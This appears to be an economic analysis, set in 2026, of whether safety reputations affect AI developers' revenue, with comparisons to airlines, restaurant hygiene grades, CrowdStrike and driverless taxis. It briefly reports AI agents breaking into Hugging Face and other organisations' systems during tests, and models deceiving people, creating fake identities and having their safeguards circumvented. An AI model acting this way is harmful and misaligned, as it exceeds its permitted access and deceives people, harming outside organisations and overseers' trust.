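Measuring loyalty would require following individual companies over time. Suppose 100 customers replace their model when a rival has a slightly better one, and 70 choose a newer model from their existing supplier. If only 50 out of 100 do so when the supplier has a worse reputation but similar switching costs, reputation might explain the difference. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many customers stay in either case.

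### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

If customers mainly buy capability, Anthropic's growth should slow when its rivals improve. Growth did slow in the third quarter of 2026, though less sharply in dollars than in percentages. Subtracting the later quarters from the nine-month total gives first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. Revenue then rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, to $16.96 billion. Part of the fall in percentage growth is therefore due to the company being larger.

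There is direct evidence that some spending moved to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Marshall reported on spending through OpenRouter, another service that offers developers many companies' models. In the week of 7 September, spending there on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Ramp's figures showed Astra overtaking Claude Fable in the same month. But Astra arrived in the last month of the quarter, so it can't explain slower growth in July and August. Disappointment with several of Anthropic's models might explain it, and thezvi mentions both this disappointment and Astra.

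Price cuts could also have slowed revenue growth without driving customers away. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. If customers used a model 80% more but paid 20% less each time, revenue would rise by only 44%. In Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, the investor Jung In Yun warned that further price competition could keep revenue from growing as strongly as usage. Some observers also blame seasonal weakness, and Anthropic's data-storage rules had made its most powerful models harder for some regulated companies to buy.

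Few customers seem to have abandoned Anthropic altogether. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic was 42.4% in June, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and rose to 43.8% in August and 44.8% in October. Companies most likely kept their Anthropic accounts and sent more of their new work elsewhere. A good reputation could have helped keep those accounts open, but so could existing contracts and the low cost of keeping a small account.

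Anthropic's recovery has not been clear either. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Vercel's customers spent more on it in October than on any other model. But on Ramp, spending on Anthropic's models rose only 0.5% that month, while spending on OpenAI's rose 2.1%. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, had argued in the spring that in AI "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*).

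### Suppliers that buyers trust for other reasons

Companies' trust in an AI supplier may have little to do with AI safety. In a16z's survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy from suppliers they already used when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. Microsoft led in both office assistants and coding tools. These buyers probably trusted Microsoft because it had supplied their email and spreadsheets for years, not because they had examined its precautions against dangerous models.

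Google benefits from old relationships too. VentureBeat's September survey found that 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini, compared with 41% for OpenAI, although the question grouped Google's AI models with its ordinary cloud services. If familiarity matters this much, a careful newcomer might lose a sale to a less careful company whose salespeople the buyer already knows.

Trust can also grow across the whole industry. About 80% of the large companies in a16z's survey were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. This wider trust brings more business to careless developers as well as careful ones.

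SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has gained business customers quickly despite a poor reputation. It had released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised. Few large companies used its models in early 2026. But the share of businesses on Ramp that paid it rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October, the fastest gain of any developer. Kharazian credits a good coding product and a popular agent. Such fast growth would be surprising if many buyers refused to deal with a developer because of its safety record. Customers may still be keeping its models away from their most sensitive work, which the index can't show.

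DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has also faced criticism over safety and security, has a very small share of US business spending on AI models. Menlo estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, receive 4% of that spending, and that DeepSeek gets 15% of the open-model portion, or about 0.6% of the total. This small share doesn't by itself show that customers distrust DeepSeek.

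Low prices explain much of this small share of spending, though. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and closed ones about $0.70. Open models handle 19% of the tokens that US businesses use, but at those prices they account for only about 4% of spending, most of which goes to Chinese developers. A company can also run an open model on its own computers without sending any data to the developer, so some buyers may distrust DeepSeek and still be happy to use its models.

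### How to isolate the effect of reputation

The best comparison would keep the model, the price and the work the same and change only what buyers know about the developer. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't do this, because they differ in all of these ways at once. Controlling statistically for benchmark scores and prices would help, but there are only a handful of leading developers and their reputations change slowly. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of a reputation for safety from the effect of anything else that stays the same about a company, such as its sales staff.

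A cloud company that sells several developers' models could run an experiment to test whether safety ratings affect what customers buy. It already offers the models under similar contracts, so procurement would be much the same for each. It could show independent safety ratings beside the models to a randomly chosen half of its customers and show the other half the usual page. Both groups would see the same models at the same prices, so a difference in what they bought over the next year would come from the ratings.

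Suppose 5,000 companies saw the ratings and 5,000 did not. If 32% of the first group and 30% of the second made the careful developer their main supplier, the ratings would have raised the developer's share by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Counting companies would work better than adding up their spending, because one very large customer could swing the total. Among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

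The cloud company could also divide the first group, showing some customers a rating for reliability, some for data security and some for precautions against catastrophe. If only the first two ratings changed what customers bought, buyers would be rewarding only the kinds of safety that protect themselves. If the experiment ran through a few new releases, it would also show whether customers who had chosen a developer for its safety stayed when a rival had the better model.

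## What have refusals, delays and accidents done to AI developers' sales?

If news suddenly changes what buyers know about one developer while its models and prices stay the same, a change in its sales probably comes from the news. Economists call this a natural experiment. During 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, had to switch off its newest models for 18 days, and admitted that its models had entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents also carried out a break-in, and the company later held back a new model over safety. None of these events was a clean natural experiment, because both companies were also releasing models and cutting prices.

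### The refusal

In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think current models were reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

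On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The ban on contractors was potentially much more expensive for Anthropic than the lost contract, because many large companies sell to the military.

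The direct loss was small. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. Even if the department had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been only 1.4% of that revenue. Anthropic said in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

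Anthropic claims much larger indirect losses. It told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic now claims to have lost billions in missed business. These are the company's own estimates, and it had a reason to stress its losses while asking judges to stop the harm.

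Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude while others waited to see how the conflict ended. Anthropic also warned investors that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Consumers, however, turned to Claude, which was the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the president's order. Some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. This was the closest thing in 2026 to a direct comparison between a developer that refused a customer and one that accepted. But free downloads bring in little money, and some people may have been reacting more to the president's attack than to Anthropic's views on weapons.

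Anthropic's total sales kept growing quickly. Its annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and passed $47 billion in May. It grew about 37% a month before the 12 February figure and at least 42% a month after it. The refusal did not visibly slow sales, but it is hard to credit the refusal with the increase either, because Ramp's payment data show that businesses had been moving to Anthropic since 2025, and The Paypers (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code.

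Anthropic's total revenue reveals little about how the refusal affected its sales, as a rough calculation shows. Financial Express's figures for staff and revenue per employee imply revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September. If the refusal cost Anthropic 1% of that, the company needed to gain about 1% in other sales to break even. If the refusal cost $2 billion, the least that "billions" could mean, the company needed to gain about 6%. Its revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period, which would easily hide an effect of either size.

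### What the courts decided

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each use in a separate court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order. In August she struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights.

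On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, so the Defense Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors relying on Anthropic's models would face legal risk and disruption unless the company won its challenge.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

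The appeals court's reasoning shows how a customer can see a developer's safety limit as a reliability problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government cited Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this concern reasonable and did not require proof that Anthropic meant any harm.

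Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation like this one. Meanwhile, rivals could take the business, and by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

### Eighteen days without the newest models

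On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces the order to a report that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the report to the White House, and at least five other companies alerted senior officials within a day. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, reviewed the public account and thought the model had worked as intended.

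Customers that had not planned for losing a model "had to scramble", Jan Karstens of Avantra told ITPro. Anthropic still beat the forecasts it had made before the suspension. In the three months to the end of June, its revenue was $11.56 billion, against a forecast of $10.9 billion, and its operating profit was $974 million, against a forecast of $559 million.

This was a fairly mild test, because few customers could have built much on a model that had been available for three days, and older Claude models kept working. If Fable 5 would have earned 10% of Anthropic's revenue during the suspension, and customers moved half of that work to older Claude models, then having the new models offline for 18 of the quarter's 91 days would have lost Anthropic about 1% of its quarterly revenue, or $115 million. Anthropic beat its forecast by much more than that.

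Any lasting damage would be harder to see. A company disrupted in June might have started testing a second supplier while still paying Anthropic. Customers may also have blamed the government. Since there was no agreement on whether Anthropic had been careless, the episode is better evidence of what an interruption costs than of whether customers punish carelessness.

### The break-ins in July

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. These were the most widely reported of a series of incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* also mentions models that deceived people, created fake identities and broke into government websites.

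According to economic theory, accidents like these should lower trust even among customers they didn't affect, because a careless developer is more likely to have a visible failure than a careful one. But the tests harmed organisations that weren't involved in them, and a bank using Claude to summarise documents would have noticed no change in its own service.

Anthropic's existing customers seem to have used more of its products in the following months. Among those that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, more than half used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic also rose slightly between June and October. Menlo Ventures estimated from a September survey that OpenAI's share of API spending was higher than a year earlier, although that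 comparison covers far more than the months around the break-ins.

Anthropic's costs are weak evidence of strong demand. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts. This capacity cost much more than what it had secured in multi-year deals. Anthropic would have had less need to buy it if customers had been leaving in large numbers, but it may have wanted some of it for training new models.

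Even the loss of a very large customer could be hard to spot. Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each, and neither had committed to a long-term contract. No customer accounted for more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. That doesn't show that either of them left, because revenue grew so much that a customer who kept spending at the same rate would have supplied less than 2% of it in 2026.

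Contracts also delay customers' reactions. A customer that signed for a year in March 2026 may have been unhappy in July but unable to leave before the following spring without paying. In the meantime, it might ask for stronger audit rights or a larger share of any damages. Agreeing would cost the developer something, but that cost wouldn't show up in quarterly revenue.

### What investors did

Investors could react much faster than customers. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's expected valuation was $2 trillion in mid-August, a few weeks after it disclosed the break-ins. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers still thought it might be worth as much as $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, then again after a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November. The timing suggests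 investors cared more about growth, costs and the wider market than about the accidents in July.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that autonomous AI can produce unintended results, and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Demand was still strong enough for the company to price its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, The Tech Portal reports. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

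Some people in finance saw safety as a commercial issue. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to scale. An investor who agreed might have paid more for Anthropic if the break-ins hadn't happened, but we can't tell from the share price how much more.

### OpenAI holds back a model

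In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved the October release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI shelved the release because of poor results in safety evaluations.

This should have reduced OpenAI's sales, but its revenue seems to have kept growing. Two sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was seeking commitments from investors, The Paypers reports. One said OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, taking annualised revenue to $50 billion, and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

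Axios had reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was already near $70 billion, again citing unnamed sources. The two reports may use different definitions. Annualised revenue can be a recent month's total revenue multiplied by 12, while recurring revenue should count only subscriptions and continuing contracts. Recurring revenue should therefore usually be the smaller figure, but here it is the larger one.

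More likely, somebody confused the forecast for December with the current level. In mid-August, The Business Times had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion. From there, it would have had to grow by about a quarter in two months to reach $50 billion by October, but by about 75% in under seven weeks to reach $70 billion by 29 September. The higher figure isn't impossible in such a fast-growing market, but $50 billion is safer to use.

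Neither figure shows that customers rewarded OpenAI for its restraint. GPT-6 Astra was new and impressive, and OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and said the cuts increased usage. Customers also lost nothing they already had when OpenAI shelved the next model.

Any loss of sales would probably appear later. If OpenAI's customers are as keen on new models as Anthropic's are, a gap in its releases would start to hurt sales around the spring of 2027, when GPT-6 Astra will be six months old. The size of the loss would depend on whether OpenAI had released something else in the meantime and how good its rivals' models were.

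Buyers may also have learned very little from the decision about how careful OpenAI is. Suppose 20% of a careful developer's models fail safety tests and it shelves all of them, while 40% of a careless developer's models fail and it shelves half. Both shelve 20% of their models, so a buyer who hears only that a developer has shelved one can't tell which kind of developer it is. To gain a reputation for care, the developer would have to reveal more, such as how it found the problem and who had the power to stop the release.

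Investors didn't abandon OpenAI after the decision. It was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment. Reports differ on its plans to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled it would not go ahead, because of mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI was waiting until 2027 to see how the market received other AI companies. If safety was the reason, part of the cost of restraint was a delay in raising money from the public, at a time when Anthropic raised about $80 billion.

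### Why the accidents probably didn't cause the slowdown

Anthropic's growth fell sharply in the quarter that began with the break-ins. The growth rates below come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026).

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% | Refusal and federal ban |
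| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% | Break-ins disclosed; second designation upheld |

If Anthropic had kept growing at its second-quarter rate, it would have earned about $28 billion in the third quarter, $11 billion more than it did. Hardly anyone would have expected a company that size to more than double again in three months, so most of the gap needs no special explanation.

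Lower prices account for a small part of the slowdown. According to Nolan, Anthropic attributed about $600 million of lost revenue to lower prices for new versions of its models and to contract discounts. Adding this revenue back would have raised growth from 47% to about 52%. The commentator thezvi did not include the break-ins among his explanations for the slowdown.

OpenAI also had an accident that month, so if accidents had made customers slow their spending, its growth should have suffered too. Instead, it told investors that its growth had accelerated. That claim came from a company trying to raise money, but spending on OpenRouter and Ramp also moved towards OpenAI in September and October. The break-ins could explain Anthropic's slowdown only if customers punished Anthropic but not OpenAI. The quality of the two companies' newest models is a simpler explanation.

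### Forgiving customers, or nowhere to go?

The accidents had little visible effect on revenue, perhaps because customers don't care much about failures that harm other people. Or customers may care but have had no better supplier to switch to, because the two leading suppliers to businesses had both had break-ins.

It is hard to tell from total sales whether customers have punished developers for accidents. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 customers, and each loses 100 of them to the other after an accident. One customer in ten has punished its supplier, but both developers still have 1,000 customers. Only records of which customers switched would show the punishment.

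The move towards OpenAI in the autumn shows that many customers could shift their spending quickly. But it doesn't settle whether accidents drive customers away, because a customer worried about accidents would not have avoided them by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI in July. A better test is whether customers moved to suppliers that had no part in either break-in.

Some customers moved to open models. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that these handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Both the June suspension and the July break-ins happened during that period. A customer running an open model on its own computers also doesn't have to worry that a government order will make the developer switch it off.

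Price is the more likely reason, though. Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Vercel's customers still spent nearly two-thirds of their money on Anthropic's models, so they seem to have sent large amounts of low-value work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for the more valuable work. Customers worried about safety would probably have moved their most sensitive work first.

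SpaceXAI has a poor record on safety, so its rapid growth among businesses in October is even harder to explain as a reaction to the accidents. A cautious company unhappy with both Anthropic and OpenAI might more naturally have chosen Google. In Menlo Ventures' September estimates, Google's share of API spending was less than half what it had been a year earlier. But much of that fall may have happened before July, so some worried customers may still have moved to Google over the summer.

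The two explanations are also closer than they seem. Customers could have switched suppliers in July, but often only by accepting a weaker model, especially for coding. A customer that stayed for this reason may have been troubled by the accident, but it valued the better model more than the chance of a safer supplier.

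## What do other industries show about reputations for safety?

The break-ins of July 2026 are only a few months old, so some customers who wanted to leave OpenAI or Anthropic because of them may not have had time to do so. Other industries have much longer records of how buyers treat safe and unsafe sellers. Airlines, restaurants, business security software and driverless cars are useful to compare because they differ in how easily buyers can see a failure and how easily they can switch sellers.

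### Passengers soon return after a crash

Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an airline crash, but not the ticket sales the airline loses afterwards. If passengers avoided airlines that had crashed, this uninsured loss would give airlines a commercial reason to fly safely. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether they did by comparing an airline's demand after a crash with an estimate of what it would have been without the crash.

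Researchers found that airline crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and they found only weak signs of an effect for later crashes. The temporary loss of demand came to about 15% of one month's revenue (1.25% of a year's), or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

Share prices fell too, but the drop was small, though statistically significant. The average loss was $4.5 million, which Borenstein and Zimmerman considered very little compared with the total cost of a crash to society. If a crash kills 100 people and society values preventing each death at $2 million, the deaths alone cost $200 million, more than 40 times the shareholders' loss.

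This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that buyers will punish carelessness, because crashes are highly visible, they kill customers, and passengers on many routes can easily choose another airline. But passengers may have been reasonable to come back, since there was little carelessness to punish if US airlines were about equally safe. Crashes are very rare, so a single one is weak evidence that an airline is careless, and the same regulator oversees all its rivals.

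*Market forces and airline safety*, by Scheraga and Ornstein, describes share price movements after accidents as large, but attributes them to investors using airline shares for short-term trading. This explanation also implies that the fall in share price gives managers no direct reason to improve safety.

Aircraft makers seem to lose more than airlines do. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer's shares lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the structure of the aircraft. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of this loss. Part of the difference arises because a structural flaw may affect every aircraft of the same design, while a crash caused by bad weather gives little reason to doubt the rest of an airline's fleet. Another reason may be that manufacturers sell to airlines,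 which employ engineers and read accident reports. A bank that buys an AI model is in some ways more like an airline choosing an aircraft than a passenger choosing a flight, although few banks know as much about AI models as airlines know about aircraft.

### Why airlines don't advertise their safety

Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, yet notes that airlines rarely compete on it openly. Based on economic theory, he expected them to do so, with some offering more safety than others, but he points to crucial market failures.

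Another, simpler explanation is that talking about safety makes people think about crashes. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, describes research by the historian Richard Popp on the unwritten rules that airline advertisers followed in the 1930s. They did not show mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of danger. Pan Am broke with this convention in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says in the article, in effect, that the whole industry gave up the word "safe" at that point.

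Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. When Amodei calls his company the safe one, he implies that AI in general is unsafe, and people who don't follow the industry closely may conclude that Anthropic's AI is unsafe too. Her example is a television advertisement that opened with a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire.

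The polls she cites show that many Americans distrust AI, but not that safety warnings are the reason. Amodei attributes this distrust to the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. More importantly, Gioino accepts that enterprise buyers and investors regard Anthropic's warnings as diligence. A bank's security team already has a questionnaire about risk, so a developer's advertisement can hardly introduce the subject. The airline convention is therefore a better guide to selling AI to the public than to selling it to large companies.

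An airline may lose only a few days' worth of sales after a visible disaster, even though its customers have strong reason to care about safety. The reputational incentive for safety would be weaker for AI developers, because the people who die in a plane crash are mostly customers, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be.

### Grade cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but from January 1998 they also issued a card for the window, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

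Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used tax records to track individual restaurants' revenue. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants received their first card months before others, and those still waiting served as a comparison group. Each city in the county could also decide when to make the cards compulsory, and until then its restaurants could choose whether to display them.

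Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once displaying the cards was compulsory, restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than they had before the cards, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B earned about 0.7% more, and those with a C about 1% less. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A earned only 3.3% more.

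Restaurants responded quickly, and by the end of 1998 about 70% were scoring above 90. Jin and Leslie found that compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.

This is the best evidence in any of these industries that buyers will pay for safety once they can see it. The county already had the information, but it affected sales only when it appeared in a simple form where people were deciding what to buy. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study of restaurants in San Francisco, found a similar effect. When the review site Yelp began posting hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%.

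However, the gain from an A may not last. Jin and Leslie were partly comparing restaurants with an A to restaurants with no card yet. Once every restaurant had a card and most had an A, customers could no longer use the card to choose among most restaurants. A restaurant would still lose money by falling to a B, but an A would no longer attract much extra business. Jin and Leslie can't show whether this happened, because their data end in 1998.

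### What the later analysis found

Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the 20% reduction in 61% of the public debates it identified.

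Ho and colleagues wanted to build on the result in an experiment with restaurant grades in Seattle. When they extended the hospital records from five years to 26, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. Contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch, seem to have been the main cause. As the outbreak ended, illness fell across southern California, including in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grade cards.

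They then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other southern counties as though those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The test produced almost the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They found that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had still clearly fallen relative to those in central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. The outbreak was concentrated in the south, so the other southern counties seem the better comparison, and that comparison gives no good evidence that the cards prevented illness.

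Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so these still stand. Together, the results suggest that a rating can change what customers buy and raise the scores of the companies it covers without any clear effect on the harm it was meant to prevent. That is a concern for people who want to publish safety ratings for AI.

Inspectors can make matters worse. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, reports serious problems with restaurant grading in practice. According to Transparency Policy, he found that grades in San Diego had become inflated and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

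### Chains, franchises and regular customers

Reputation could also keep restaurants clean without hygiene grade cards. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that chain restaurants have a reason to be clean that independent restaurants lack. If one branch makes people ill, customers may avoid the others, so the chain's owner has more to lose.

This works less well for franchises, where an independent owner pays to use the chain's name. An owner who spends less on cleaning keeps all of the savings, while other branches share the damage to the chain's reputation. Jin and Leslie found that franchised restaurants tended to take advantage of the chain's reputation in this way. AI developers face a mild version of this problem if the cloud companies that sell their models check customers less strictly than the developers do.

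Both chain and independent restaurants had stronger incentives to be clean in areas where more of their customers were regulars. This fits the theory that sellers take more care when they expect buyers to come back. Yet only about a quarter of restaurants in Los Angeles had hygiene good enough for an A before the introduction of hygiene grade cards, and the cards brought a significant improvement. Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be "a poor substitute for full information".

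The lesson of restaurant hygiene grades for a careful AI developer is to give buyers usable evidence of its precautions while they are choosing. But a restaurant inspector can measure the temperature of a fridge and look for cockroaches, and visits each restaurant about twice a year. Hygiene failures are also common enough to count. Nobody can count catastrophes in the same way, so an A for preventing them would have to rest on much more indirect evidence.

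### CrowdStrike after the outage

CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' computers against attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows machines, stopping work in hospitals, banks and airports. The failure was obvious and clearly CrowdStrike's fault. But removing security software from every computer in a large company takes months and can leave gaps in its defences, so leaving CrowdStrike would have been expensive.

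Very few customers left CrowdStrike. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, the company reported gross retention of 97%, meaning that the customers who left had provided 3% of the previous year's subscription revenue. It also reported quarterly revenue of $1.06 billion, 25% more than a year earlier.

The punishment shows up more clearly in net revenue retention, which also counts changes in how much the remaining customers spend. Latka, which publishes data on software companies, reports that CrowdStrike's fell from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025. The company had about $3.4 billion in recurring revenue at the start of that year, so the seven points were worth roughly $240 million annually. The discounts and extra products it offered customers to make up for the outage probably explain much of the fall. Some of it might have happened anyway, because large software companies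 often find it harder to keep expanding their existing accounts.

Net new recurring revenue, the amount by which annual subscriptions grew during a quarter, is also useful because customers can refuse to buy more without removing anything. It fell by nearly a third, from about $223 million in the quarter to October 2023 to about $153 million a year later, in the first full quarter after the outage. So customers stayed but bought less, as one would expect if switching costs were protecting the company.

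This did not last either. CrowdStrike added $265 million in the same quarter of 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025) and $419 million in that quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Market Inference's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026) reports that net revenue retention had recovered to 115% by January 2026. By November 2026 CrowdStrike was strong enough to agree to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares.

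Part of the recovery may have come from customers who started paying for products they had first received free or at a discount. Demand for security was also rising. The chief executive, George Kurtz, credited what he called "the Mythos moment" with persuading companies that they needed protection when they adopted AI (CrowdStrike (2026)). So although the outage did no visible lasting damage to the company's growth, we can't conclude from the figures that customers had forgiven it.

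Airline passengers whose flights were disrupted filed proposed class actions, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. They were not CrowdStrike customers, so they had no subscription to cancel and could punish the company only by suing or by complaining to the airline.

The case suggests that an AI developer with a good reputation may gain fewer customers than it hopes from a rival's serious failure, because the rival can keep most of its accounts by giving discounts. However, companies replace AI models much faster than security software, and many already pay two developers. After a similar failure, an AI customer could send most of its work to another model within days while keeping its old account open, so the developer that failed might lose more business, and lose it sooner.

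### Cruise and Waymo

The driverless taxi industry comes closest to showing a careful developer outlasting a faster rival. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and spent more than a decade on development before it served the public widely. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was trying to expand into many cities at once. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

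A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city but did not ask the same of Waymo.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise's staff had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging.

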